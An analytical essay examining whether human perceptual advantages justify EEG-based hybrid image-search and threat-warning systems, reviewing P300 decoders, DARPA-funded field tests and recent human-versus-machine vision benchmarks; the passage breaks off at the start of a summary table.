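# Do human advantages in perception justify hybrid human-machine decision systems?

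## The argument, and the brain signals it relies on

In a hybrid decision system, the output depends on both a machine classifier and a person. In most hybrids, the person answers deliberately, by pressing a key or marking an image. Others take the answer from a recording of the person's brain activity. Engineers have built these brain-recording systems mainly to search large image collections, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded several of the early ones. Si, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Group-member selection for RSVP-based collaborative brain-computer interfaces*, list policing, mammogram screening and geoscience as further uses.

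An analyst who works with such a system watches pictures flash up in one place on a screen, ten every second, while electrodes on her scalp record her brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). *Rapid image analysis using neural signals* (Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which seven military image analysts searched for surface-to-air missile sites this way. The researchers cut large satellite photographs into tiles, each covering 0.09 square kilometres, and showed them in bursts of about five seconds. The analysts pressed a key when they saw a site. A computer compared the EEG that followed each tile with the EEG the same analyst had produced after known targets in training. It gave every tile a score between 0 and 1, in which the brain signal counted twice as much as the key press, and drew the scores as contours over the original photograph.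 The analyst could zoom in on the high-scoring areas and check them.

### Four premises

The case for such systems has four premises:

1. People outperform machines on some perceptual tasks.
2. Enough of that advantage survives when a computer reads it from the brain at speed.
3. Person and machine together do better than the better of the two alone, a result known as complementarity.
4. The arrangement leaves human judgement in place wherever a decision calls for it.

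Together, the argument runs, these justify hybrid systems.

Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues (2010) set out most of the argument in *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor*. People recognise objects at a glance, whatever the pose, lighting or scale. They estimated that machine vision this general was "many years, if not decades, away", so it made more sense to combine human and computer vision than to wait. MIT Technology Review (2006) had already said that computers could not "tell a prowler from a postman". Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Session Dataset for Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces*, still thought that machine vision took a lot of resources to train and generalised poorly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same case for hidden objects in *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection*. They argue that the human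 brain copes with clutter and partial concealment, that searching by hand takes too long, and that a brain-computer interface removes the delay. Premise 1 has been worded in nearly the same way for two decades, while machine vision has changed a great deal, so evidence from 2010 settles little about whether the premise holds now.

The first three premises are empirical, and an experiment could refute any of them. Premise 4 is normative, so we can't establish which outputs a person ought to have reviewed from a log of which ones she did review and for how long. In the engineering papers, researchers mostly build this premise into their systems rather than argue for it. The search systems of Sajda and colleagues and of Mathan and colleagues both end with a screen on which the analyst confirms or rejects what the computer has flagged.

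Premise 3 also does not follow from premises 1 and 2. If an analyst sees better than the machine and her brain signal preserves that advantage, she might do best without the machine. A person who is worse than the machine on average can still improve the result if she makes mistakes on different images than the machine does.

### From picture to score

These systems try to detect the P300, a change in the EEG about 300 milliseconds or more after a person encounters a rare item they are looking for. Sajda and colleagues interpret it as a shift of attention towards the item. Mathan and colleagues put responses of this kind at 1 to 10 microvolts, against background activity of 10 to 100, and a blink or a tensed facial muscle can hide them completely. Psychologists traditionally dealt with this noise by showing the same item many times and averaging the recordings. In an image search, the repeats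 would use up the time the system is supposed to save, so it has to work from a single response, combining the signals from many electrodes.

Rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) creates the conditions for a P300 by showing images one after another in the same place, often around ten a second, with only a few targets among them. Zheng and colleagues put four pictures of people among every hundred street scenes. They kept the four at least half a second apart, since viewers tend to miss a target that comes too soon after another. When a computer has already picked out the images most likely to be targets, targets may no longer be rare enough, so Sajda and colleagues mix in other images as distractors. They show five to ten images a second, depending on the difficulty of the task. Yang and colleagues, whose objects are camouflaged, show one a second.

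People take a variable time to press a key, so at ten images a second it becomes hard to tell which image they meant. The timing of the brain's response to an image varies less. Sajda and colleagues add that a viewer who must answer may over-analyse the image and set a higher threshold for responding than a first pass needs.

The decoder is the program that classifies a stretch of EEG as the response to a target or to a non-target. Their decoder uses the one second of EEG after each image. With 64 electrodes and about 100 samples from each, that is about 6,400 numbers, which it reduces to a single number in two steps.

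First it divides the second into ten windows of 100 milliseconds. Within window *k* it multiplies the voltage at each electrode by a weight and adds the results:

*yₖ(t)* = Σᵢ *wₖᵢ xᵢ(t)*

Here *xᵢ(t)* is the voltage at electrode *i* at time *t*. A training algorithm picks the weights *w* that best separate responses to targets from responses to non-targets. Each window has its own set, because the pattern on the scalp changes as the response unfolds. The decoder then weights the windows and adds them up:

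*y* = Σₖ *vₖ* Σₜ *yₖ(t)*

A high *y* means that the response resembles a response to a target. The program learns both sets of weights from a training session of 25 to 35 blocks, typically of 100 images each, in which the experimenters know where the targets are. The training images need not resemble the ones the analyst will later search. The decoder learns to recognize her reaction, and Sajda and colleagues say explicitly that it is not designed to identify what she saw.

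A pulse in the recording marks the moment each picture appears. In an earlier satellite-image study by Mathan and colleagues, responses to targets and non-targets began to diverge after about 150 milliseconds. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the P300 peaked near 400 milliseconds. At ten images a second, four more pictures have appeared by then, so neighbouring responses overlap and the program needs the pulses to match each stretch of EEG to its picture. The decoder of Zheng and colleagues uses the first half second of EEG after each picture, and the one described above uses a full second, so neither can produce a score sooner than that. In live tests by Zheng and colleagues, the computer showed viewers the nine highest-scoring pictures from each ten-second run of a hundred. These systems are fast because each image takes only a tenth of a second to view, but the score for any one image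 arrives no sooner than a quick key press would.

### Measuring a decoder

Suppose a decoder scores 100 pictures, four of them targets, and reports every picture that scores above a threshold. It reports three of the four targets and gives 12 false alarms among the 96 non-targets.

Its plain accuracy is 87%, but a program that reported nothing would score 96%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of targets and the share of non-targets classified correctly. Here that is the average of 75% and 87.5%, or about 81%, while the program that reports nothing scores 50%.

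Both figures depend on the threshold, but the AUC does not. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random target above a random non-target, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 96 = 384 pairs of a target and a non-target. Suppose that no non-target outscores the best target, two outscore the second, six outscore the third, and thirty outscore the fourth, which the decoder missed. The non-target then scores higher in 38 pairs and the target in the other 346, so the AUC is 346/384, or 0.90. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the fourth target would raise the false alarms from 12 to 30 but leave the AUC unchanged.

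Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between a detector's average responses to targets and to non-targets, in units of its noise. If both sets of responses follow bell curves of the same width, d′ is *z*(share of targets reported) − *z*(share of non-targets reported), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, d′ is 0.67 − (−1.15) = 1.82. Under the same assumption, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to an AUC of 0.92.

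None of these three measures reflects how rare the targets are. With four targets among 10,000 pictures and the same error rates, the decoder would find three of the targets and raise about 1,250 false alarms.

The invented decoder is good by the field's standards. Sajda and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.76 for the two-step decoder over 14 recordings from five people, and 0.91 for a method too slow to run live. *EEGFaceSem* (Ma, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests current decoders on faces shown at two a second. The best average AUC was 0.74 for a decoder trained on the viewer's own data and 0.77 for one trained on other people's. Viewers in that study looked for attributes such as hair colour or a smile, so the figures don't show a lack of progress since 2010, but a single brain response is still hard to decode.

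### What the system does with the response

Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, a legal study of brain-controlled weapons, distinguishes active from reactive brain-computer interfaces. An active interface reads a command the user forms on purpose: a soldier imagines pressing a button, and a remote gun fires. A reactive one reads a response that a stimulus evokes. Image search is reactive. The analyst has chosen to look for missile sites and can stop whenever she likes, but she issues no command about any particular tile. (Whether the response even waits for her awareness is in dispute.)

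The distinction is not always clear in practice. *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers*, a review, describes a device that flashes letters one at a time and selects the one that evokes a response. The signal is reactive, but it also reflects a choice, because the user wanted that letter and was waiting for it. How much of a decision a reactive signal conveys depends on what the system does next, and there are four main possibilities.

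A hybrid system can use the brain signal as a label for training a machine. In a second system built by Sajda and colleagues, a person views a sample of images, the decoder marks those that caught her attention, and a vision program looks for similar ones in the rest of the collection. The program also reverses labels that fit badly with the others, so one stray response has limited effect.

The missile search used the signal to filter what a person later inspects, and a US threat-warning system for soldiers applied the same idea to live video. This is image triage, a fast first pass that ranks or filters images for closer inspection. Missed targets are a more serious problem than false alarms, because the analyst will catch a false alarm within seconds of zooming in but may never look again at a target that was ranked low.

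Another option is to count the brain signal as a vote and combine it with the machine's score or with other people's answers. *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments* used the signal only to estimate how confident each person was, then weighted their deliberate answers by that estimate. Yang and colleagues give the signal much more influence. For the images on which their vision model has the lowest confidence, the decoder's output replaces the model's, and no one rechecks the images.

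Finally, the signal can trigger an action. Spellers work this way, and *Evaluation of Different Types of Stimuli in an Event-Related Potential-Based Brain–Computer Interface* mentions people with severe paralysis controlling home appliances. A wrong letter is easy to delete, but Koecke considers a hypothetical armed vehicle that fires when its operator's brain responds to a target. Each of the 12 false alarms in the example would then cause a burst of gunfire.

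The same decoder, with the same AUC, could serve in all four roles, but the roles differ in how much the system relies on the signal. This difference is clearer if we separate perceiving, which is registering that something is there, from judging, which is deciding what it is and what anyone should do about it. Sajda and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they note that someone who sees a picture for 50 milliseconds may know that it contained a car but not which model. In one of their illustrations, the decoder picks out soldiers, as intended, but also a man whose hairstyle had caught the viewer's eye.

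The human advantage in premise 1 is in perception, whereas premise 4 and the legal standard of meaningful human control that bears on it concern judgment. An analyst who examines a hotspot can consider whether the site is still in use or is a decoy. At a tenth of a second per tile, she has no time to do this, and a launcher and a convincing decoy could well evoke the same P300.

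## The image-search systems that made the case

In the mid-2000s, US intelligence agencies had far more satellite imagery than their analysts could look at. Mathan, Ververs and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Neurotechnology for Image Analysis* that no one looked at most of it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded teams at Columbia University, Honeywell and the University of California San Diego to find out whether EEG could speed up the search. Paul Sajda of Columbia told MIT Technology Review that his group hoped to make it 300 percent faster.

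### Searching satellite photographs

The Columbia group built the first of these systems. In *Cortically coupled computer vision for rapid image search*, Gerson, Parra and Sajda (2006) showed people a rapid sequence of pictures and decoded their EEG in real time. The computer then used the EEG to move likely targets toward the front of the sequence. The pictures were much simpler than satellite photographs. Healy and Smeaton, who worked on the same kind of search at Dublin City University, describe them in *Optimising the Number of Channels in EEG-Augmented Image Search* as forest scenes, some with a person in them.

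Honeywell's 2007 study compared the technique with ordinary searching. The targets were three golf courses, an oil depot and a tanker, all in one satellite image of a peninsula. Seventeen Honeywell engineers and scientists searched the image by panning and zooming. Six graduate students viewed the same image as a sequence of 783 tiles, in most cases for 75 milliseconds each, while a computer combined their EEG with their key presses. The Honeywell staff took 7.2 minutes on average to find 80% of the targets, and the students took 1.33 minutes. But all seventeen staff eventually found all five targets, while two of the six students had found at most four after two passes. The students had seen target-free tiles from the same image during training, which may have helped them.

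Honeywell's later search for missile sites, described in the previous section, was a fairer test because the same seven professional analysts used both the EEG system and conventional mapping software. Mathan and colleagues report that the analysts covered 0.86 square kilometres a second with the EEG system and 0.15 with the conventional software. At those rates, searching a 200-square-kilometre image would take about 4 minutes instead of 22. The analysts found 96% of the targets with the EEG system and averaged 3.9 false alarms, compared with 87% and 0.8 with the conventional software, but neither difference was statistically significant.

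The sixfold gain in speed seems to count only the time the pictures were on the screen. Each tile covered 0.09 square kilometres, so the six analysts who saw ten tiles a second got through 0.9 square kilometres a second. The seventh needed 150 milliseconds a tile and got through 0.6. The average is 0.86, which matches the figure in the paper. That figure therefore leaves out the pauses between bursts, whose length the analysts chose, and the time an analyst would need to zoom in on the high-scoring areas. The accuracy figure also leaves out this final check, because the researchers counted a target as found if a high-scoring area overlapped it, whether or not an analyst had confirmed it. With so few areas to check, the real saving may still have been large, but it was less than sixfold.

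The San Diego team, which included researchers from three other Californian universities, asked viewers to press a button only after each burst of pictures. Its prototype recorded up to 256 channels of EEG (UCSD, 2007). The team later tested a version in which volunteers looked for small airplanes that the researchers had pasted into a satellite image of London. They saw twelve pictures a second, in bursts of about four seconds. Seven volunteers returned for a second session, in which a decoder trained on the first session reached a median AUC of 0.87. Individual viewers' scores ranged from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95.

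This experiment allows a rough comparison between what people reported and what their EEG contained. After about a third of the bursts that included an airplane, the viewer answered that there had been none. Within those bursts, the decoder still separated the airplane pictures from the rest with a median AUC of 0.83. So the EEG can contain information that is missing from a button press. However, the viewers had to give a single answer for 49 pictures, seconds after the airplane appeared, which is harder than pressing a key when they see it.

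The San Diego researchers were also unsure that the method would save time in practice. A viewer who sees twelve pictures a second can't move her eyes around each one, so the tiles have to be small. They also have to overlap in case a target falls on a boundary, and viewers need frequent breaks. The team concluded that an expert with good zooming software might be faster, particularly where landmarks let her skip whole areas, such as the sea when she is looking for trucks.

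### Three architectures

These early systems used a computer mainly to decode the EEG. Sajda and colleagues added programs that analysed the pictures themselves, and distinguished three ways to combine such a program with a viewer.

In a machine-first system, the vision program searches the whole photograph and passes its best candidates to the viewer, whose EEG then ranks them. The designers make the program permissive, so it lets through nearly every target along with many false alarms for the viewer to weed out. The program also centres each candidate in its tile, because the EEG response is much weaker when a target appears off to one side. This arrangement works only if the designers know what the target looks like, and the viewer never sees any target the program misses.

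Sajda and colleagues tested a machine-first system on a satellite image of about 450 million pixels that contained missile sites. Their program picked out 40 tiles, which five people viewed at five pictures a second, mixed with 760 distractors. Also ranking the tiles by the viewers' EEG responses roughly halved the false positives compared with the program alone. When the participants worked through the ranked list, they found targets about four times as fast as without help.

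Much of that fourfold gain may have come from the vision program, which had reduced 450 million pixels to 40 tiles before the EEG played any part. The researchers did not test how fast people could have searched those 40 tiles without the EEG. Showing all 800 pictures took 160 seconds, long enough to look at each of the 40 tiles for four seconds. The halving of false positives is a best case. It assumes a threshold just low enough to catch every target, which the researchers could find only because they knew where the targets were.

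In a brain-first system, described in the previous section, the EEG labels a sample of images and the program then learns from them. This suits searches in which nobody can describe the target in advance. Sajda and colleagues tried it with helipads, showing ten pictures a second. Of the 20 tiles that the EEG ranked highest, 45% were false positives, and the program's corrections reduced this to 15%. In another analysis in the same paper, the error rate for EEG alone was about 65%. The program was correcting a noisy human signal, whereas the usual argument for hybrids is that people correct the machine's mistakes. The researchers had also centred every helipad in its tile beforehand, which nobody could do in a search for unknown objects.

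In a tightly coupled system, the program and the viewer assess the images in parallel. The system then combines their final scores, or the features behind those scores, into a single measure of confidence. Sajda and colleagues gave no results for this design. It prevents either the program or the viewer from screening out a target before the other assesses it, but only if the viewer looks at every image, and then the program saves her no viewing time.

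### The Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System

In 2008, DARPA began adapting the machine-first design for soldiers watching a live scene. The Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System was meant to spot people and vehicles at a distance when no drone or advanced radar was available. HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, was one of the main developers. According to Microwave Journal's *HRL to continue work on bio inspired cognitive technology threat warning system*, the first prototype had a 20-by-20-degree field of view, and HRL tested it at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The next version widened the view to 120 degrees.

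DARPA described the finished system in *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012). A 120-megapixel video camera on a tripod filmed the scene. Algorithms on a laptop or larger computer picked out regions that might contain a threat. An operator in an EEG cap then viewed about ten of these regions a second, and the computer used her brain signals to select the regions that mattered. DARPA tested the system in the desert at Yuma, in tropical terrain in Hawaii and in open country at Camp Roberts in California.

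The camera and algorithms alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. Adding an operator in the EEG cap cut that to five an hour. The complete system recognised 91% of targets, or 100% with a commercial radar added. DARPA said existing equipment, such as binoculars, cameras and portable radars, missed at least 47% of targets.

Journalists soon made these figures sound like the results of a single controlled experiment. Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* (2012) compared the 91% with a 53% detection rate for traditional cameras. DARPA had not reported testing the two on the same scenes, and a wide, high-resolution camera might find more targets than binoculars even without an EEG cap. HRL claimed in *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System* (2011) that the system had outperformed expert binocular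 users in desert and tropical field tests, but it gave no numbers. The 91% was the detection rate of the whole system, but Fox News' *Military's new binoculars read brain waves to find danger* described it as a "91 percent improvement, thanks to those brain waves". DARPA did not publish the rate without the EEG cap, so the release doesn't show whether the cap raised or lowered it.

### What the field tests can show

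DARPA compared the algorithms alone with the algorithms plus an operator in an EEG cap. The second condition added both a person who looked at the candidates and a device that read her brain activity. To separate their effects, DARPA would have needed a third condition in which the same operator looked at the same candidates and pressed a button instead, but the release doesn't describe one. The drop from 810 false alarms to five is therefore evidence that adding a person helps, but it doesn't show whether reading her brain activity contributed.

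Pressing a button would have been a serious alternative to using the cap. At 810 false alarms an hour, an operator has more than four seconds for each, whereas Honeywell's analysts, most of whom saw each picture for a tenth of a second, pressed a key when they spotted a target. The stronger argument for the cap is that it could spare the operator an hour of continuous checking. DARPA's programme manager, Gill Pratt, said that the prototype reduced the load on the operator, and HRL Laboratories had planned to measure workload in the last phase, but the release contains no workload measurements.

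Evidence from other experiments on EEG and buttons is mixed. *Single-trial analysis of EEG during rapid visual discrimination*, which covers the Columbia method, reports that image search worked better with EEG triage than with a strictly behavioural response. But Mathan and colleagues note that key presses are the better guide for some people. They published results only for the two signals combined, so their experiment can't settle the question either.

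The figure of five false alarms is also hard to reconcile with what decoders achieved in the laboratory. Suppose that the decoder did all the filtering, from one brain response to each candidate. It would have rejected 805 of the 810 false alarms, or 99.4%. It would also have let through at least 91% of the targets the algorithms found, since otherwise the whole system could not have recognised 91%. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, then

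d′ = 1.34 − (−2.50) = 3.84

which corresponds to an AUC above 0.99. The San Diego decoder had a median AUC of 0.87, and the best method that Sajda and colleagues tested averaged 0.91. Even with averaging, a decoder like San Diego's would need about six independent viewings of every candidate to reach a d′ of 3.84.

The field figures could still be right. People and vehicles moving through a desert may evoke a clearer response than a small airplane in a satellite photograph of London. The system may have shown each candidate several times. Or the operators may have taken a second, deliberate look at the flagged images before anyone counted the false alarms, in which case much of the improvement would have come from ordinary inspection.

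It is unclear whether they took that second look. In the satellite systems, an analyst made the final check. DARPA's release mentions images cued "for operator review", but this seems to refer to the rapid viewing. DARPA did not explain what happened after the EEG marked an image as significant. The answer affects how much credit the decoder deserves and determines whether the person was making a decision or only supplying a signal.

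DARPA also did not define the "2,304 target events per hour" from which the five false alarms came. If these were real targets, one appeared every 1.6 seconds, which is hard to believe of a field test. More plausibly, they may have been the pictures shown to the operator, who at ten a second would have seen them all in under four minutes. Five false alarms would then be an error rate of about 0.2%. But this reading leaves the number of real targets unknown, and without that number we can't work out how far a soldier could trust an alarm. A system that recognised 91% of threats would give about nine correct alarms alongside the five false ones if there were ten real threats an hour, but most of its alarms would be false if there were only one.

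HRL's technical publications deal mainly with how to present the pictures. *Optimal detection of objects in images and videos using electroencephalography (EEG)* (Khosla, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2011) presents a way to learn the best order and describes its results as preliminary. According to an HRL patent, *System for optimal rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP)* (Khosla, Huber and Bhattacharyya, 2014), a picture that looks very different from the one before it can evoke a P300 even when it contains no target. The patented system measures how similar the pictures are, records how strongly the viewer's brain reacts to each change, and rearranges the sequence to avoid these false responses. A live scene full of sudden changes would make this problem worse.

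HRL made its strongest claim five years after the field tests. Bhattacharyya, Khosla and Huber (2017), in *Optimized static and video EEG rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) paradigm*, used a motion detector to decide whether to show each region as a still picture or a short video. They reported perfect classification, apparently meaning an AUC of 1, on a series of regions taken from video. If the system performed that well in the field, it would be more than enough to explain DARPA's figures. But a series of selected regions is a much easier test than hours of surveillance, and no outside group seems to have repeated the experiment or the field trials.

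DARPA announced in 2012 that the technology was moving to the Army's Night Vision Lab. There seems to be no public account of what the Army did with it, so the evidence for its performance still comes from the agency that paid for it and a company that built it. The lack of a public account doesn't show that the system failed, since armies don't publish everything they test. At Columbia, Sajda's Laboratory for Intelligent Imaging and Neural Computing moved on from image triage to interfaces that detect the brain's natural responses to events in real surroundings.

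### The machines of the time

These results also depend on how good the vision programs were. The program that Sajda and colleagues used to find missile sites relied on shapes and rules that its designers had largely specified by hand. For example, it described an airfield as straight lines for the runways plus buildings, which it also broke down into lines. It then used formal logic to weigh the evidence that these parts formed a target. A separate component sorted the terrain into types such as forest and desert by comparing its texture with labelled examples. HRL's algorithms imitated how the human visual cortex scans a scene. They could pick out a passing bird or a swaying branch, which DARPA described as possible signs of a threat.

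Both programs predate the deep neural networks that now dominate machine vision. One set of algorithms produced the 810 false alarms an hour in about 2012, and the operator's contribution looks large partly because that number is so high. A detector that found as many targets with only 20 false alarms an hour would leave her at most 20 to remove. With three minutes to examine each one, she would have little reason to view them at ten a second. The remaining false alarms might also be harder for her to recognise than most of the 810, so her success with the old ones is a poor guide to how well she would do.

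## Whether people still see better than machines

Researchers who build brain-reading systems still cite the weakness of machine vision as a reason for building them. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wrote in *PSAEEGNet* that computer vision is prone to disturbances in complex environments and recognises less there. However, their experiments compared only programs for decoding EEG and did not test a vision program against the viewers. Zheng and colleagues also compared only EEG methods, although their viewers' task, finding people in street scenes, is among the most common jobs for commercial detectors. The evidence for premise 1 has to come from elsewhere, mainly from psychologists and computer scientists who show people and machines the same pictures.

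Those who argue that people see better than machines say that human vision is fast, learns from few examples, copes with noise and unfamiliar conditions, uses context, and picks out what matters for the task. People could still have some of these advantages and have lost others.

### What makes a comparison fair

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, developed a method for comparing people with neural networks that later researchers have largely followed. The networks of the time sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, including over a hundred breeds of dog, which few people can name. The researchers therefore used 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and added up a network's scores for all the breeds to get its score for "dog". People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise to limit further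 processing in the brain. This made the comparison fairer, because the networks processed each picture in a single pass.

The right viewing time depends on what the comparison is for. An exposure of 200 milliseconds is close to the conditions of rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), where a viewer often sees each image for 100 milliseconds, but it would be unfair to an analyst who can study a photograph for a minute. Training also affects the comparison, because blurred pictures are no longer an unfamiliar problem for a network that has been trained on them.

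Who scores higher can also depend on whether machines are compared with the average person or with a group. *DistortBench* (2026) tested people and 18 vision-language models (systems that take both images and text) on identifying the type of distortion in a picture. The best model was right 61.9% of the time and the average person 60.2%, but a majority vote among people was right 65.7% of the time. The sample of people was small, so the vote's lead over the best model is uncertain.

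### Distorted and unfamiliar pictures

In 2018, people were clearly better than machines at recognising degraded pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested three well-known networks on twelve kinds of degraded picture and collected about 83,000 human answers. The networks matched people when only the colours changed, but people did better on everything else, and by a wide margin on blur, rotation and random noise.

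The researchers then trained networks on the distortions. A network could beat people on the distortion it was trained on, but the skill hardly transferred to others. One network learned to recognise objects through salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white. It did no better than chance with uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of each pixel by a random amount, although the two look much alike to people.

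Three years later, people had lost most of their lead. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, again showing each picture for 200 milliseconds. The best networks were more accurate than people on twelve sets. People were still ahead on the other five, which were sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Averaged over all 17 sets, the best network scored 83% and people scored below 74%. The size of the training set made more difference than the design of the network, and the best network had trained on 300 million images.

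That much training makes the result harder to interpret. Photographs on the web already include blur, noise and compression faults, so if a network learned from hundreds of millions of them, its training data may have included the test distortions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small pictures, and another reduces it to bent vertical lines. Nineteen students had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and chose among 16 categories. They were offered cash bonuses for accuracy. The researchers ran 58 models on the same task.

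The best person and the best model were about level on three of the distortions, and people beat every model on the most extreme version of the vertical lines. On the other three, which covered the object with stickers, geometric shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark, the best model was far ahead. Short exposure can't explain the human losses, since people saw each image for 2.5 seconds, long enough to show 25 pictures in a typical rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) stream. The comparison slightly favours the machines. Li and colleagues took the best performer separately for each condition, whereas a buyer has to pick one model in advance, and they had 58 models to choose from but only 19 people.

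People seem to have best kept their advantage over machines on blurred images. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data after ranking every distortion by how far it lowered human accuracy, which put distortions such as blur and low contrast on one scale of difficulty. Models were usually more accurate than people on the easiest pictures, but people often did better on heavily blurred ones. This could matter in surveillance, where haze can blur a distant vehicle. However, the reanalysis isn't independent confirmation because it reuses the human answers from 2021, and the models had no special training on blur.

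These studies also show that people and models make mistakes on different pictures, even when they are equally accurate. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency:

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the share of pictures on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong, and *e* is the share expected by chance given how accurate each is. If both are right 95% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of pictures. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. In the 2021 study, the most accurate network had an average κ of only 0.17 with people. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, reached 0.28. Four years later, Li and colleagues still found values between 0 and 0.4.

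*Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* describes an experiment that varied how long people saw each picture and compared their mistakes with those of ten networks. At every exposure, even the shortest, people's mistakes resembled other people's more than they resembled any network's. After seeing ordinary pictures for 17 milliseconds, people already agreed about which ones were hard. Someone viewing pictures in rapid succession may therefore catch some targets that a model misses, even if the model is more accurate overall.

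### Tasks that take more than a glance

People's clearest lead today is in tasks that need several seconds of looking. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) created 17 such tasks for *An Exam for Active Observers*. For example, viewers count the separate regions of grassland in what looks like an aerial photograph, follow a rope through its crossings, or find the differences between two panels. Three people working at their own pace averaged 96.1% on 85 items. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models in the main comparison, solved nine items, or 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. AI agents that could write and run their own image-processing code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%.

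Three people is a small sample, but the lowest score was 94.1%, so a larger sample would hardly change the result. The choice of tasks matters more, because Zhang and colleagues designed tasks that nobody could solve from a single description of the image, where they suspected models were weak. The experiment shows that people have a large lead on such tasks, but it doesn't measure their lead across everyday vision.

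Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found gaps when they gave eight models a newer test, *HumanSightBench*, with 2,876 short visual questions. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65.6%, although the researchers counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right. It solved 84% of the line-tracing questions but only 27.5% of the counting questions. In one example, it had to count the rings in a picture that were the same colour as a marked ring. The answer was 106, and the model's three attempts were 56, 78 and 121.

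The best model scored 65.6%, so it still fails on many questions that people find simple. But Su and colleagues kept only questions that three people had all answered correctly, and discarded those that were already easy for models. People could also zoom in on the originals. The score therefore doesn't show that the model performs a third worse than people, or how often it would fail in ordinary use.

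Results for other visual skills are more even. In *AppCon-Bench* (2026), people matched materials by appearance correctly 80%, 77% and 64% of the time on three tasks, significantly more often than the models. When there was no reference sample to match, most of the larger models did as well as people or better. *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (2026) covers nine elementary judgements involved in reading a graph, such as judging shading or direction. The networks' average error was 2.71 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.16 for people, but their accuracy varied more across the kinds of judgement.

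People need time to search a picture, which is a problem for brain-reading systems that use RSVP. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) cites older experiments in which people who saw a display only briefly could no longer count its contents exactly. Its author predicts that people without time to search would do about as badly as the models, but has not tested this. At ten pictures a second, nobody can follow a rope through its crossings. RSVP therefore removes the viewing time that people's largest lead over machines depends on, though an analyst who zooms in afterwards gets it back.

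### Examples, context and purpose

Children provide good evidence that human vision needs relatively little training. According to *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, young children recognise distorted objects nearly as well as adults do. If this ability came from experience alone, it should improve as children see more. The networks in the 2021 comparison, by contrast, improved mainly by training on more images, up to 940 million.

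But someone choosing between a person and a machine can use a model that has already had this training, and needs to know which of them learns a *new* target better from a handful of pictures. To find out, an experimenter would have to show both the same few photographs of, say, an unfamiliar launcher, and then have both search the same images. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) comes close to this design. The researchers tested nineteen models under a protocol matched to the human one, giving each model four labelled examples before it judged which portraits were real. Two of the models beat the average young adult. The result doesn't show how much the four examples helped, since both the people and the models had already been exposed to many faces.

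The claim about context is that people use the surroundings to work out what an unclear object is, such as guessing that a grey smudge on a runway is probably an aircraft. Models use surroundings too, and Li and colleagues suspect that background pixels explain some of their models' success. One example from Su and colleagues suggests that models can rely on context too much. A comic-strip shouting bubble contained the letters "cirto", and four leading models all read "grito", the Spanish for "shout". One example can't show how common this is. A fair test would show the same objects in helpful, neutral and misleading surroundings, and none of these experiments did that.

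The hardest claim to test is that people are better at knowing what is relevant, because a good vision test settles this in advance. Su and colleagues rewrote their questions until independent annotators agreed on what was being asked. This measures perception more cleanly but leaves the viewer nothing to decide about relevance. An analyst ordered to report anything unusual near a port has to decide for herself what counts as unusual. To compare her with a model, an experimenter would have to give both the same vague briefing and have experts grade their reports, which would test judgment as much as perception.

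### Speed

Legal writing about brain-controlled weapons still contains the claim that the brain reacts faster than any computer. This confuses how long a person needs to see a picture with how long she needs to respond to it.

*Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* reports that people can detect a target in a stream of pictures shown for only 13 milliseconds each, although they do better with more time. Responding takes much longer, and *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* puts the quickest responses at 150 to 200 milliseconds. Responses to difficult pictures take longer, and people make more mistakes when they have to hurry.

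Reading the response from the brain doesn't remove this delay, since Zheng and colleagues' decoder needs half a second of EEG after each picture. Object detectors can process live video as it arrives. At 30 frames a second, a detector has about 33 milliseconds for each frame and would process 15 frames in that half second.

The claim makes even less sense for a hybrid system, because a computer has to decode the brain signal before the system can act on it. In DARPA's threat-warning system, algorithms also searched the scene before the operator saw any of it, so her response could only add to the time the computer had already taken.

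A vision-language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers can take longer than a person would, so a person may answer faster than a particular model on a particular task. This does not show that people are faster than all computers. On speed, the evidence can only support the claim that a brain signal may arrive sooner than the same person's considered answer.

### Where premise 1 holds

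| Task | Conditions for people | Do people still do better? |
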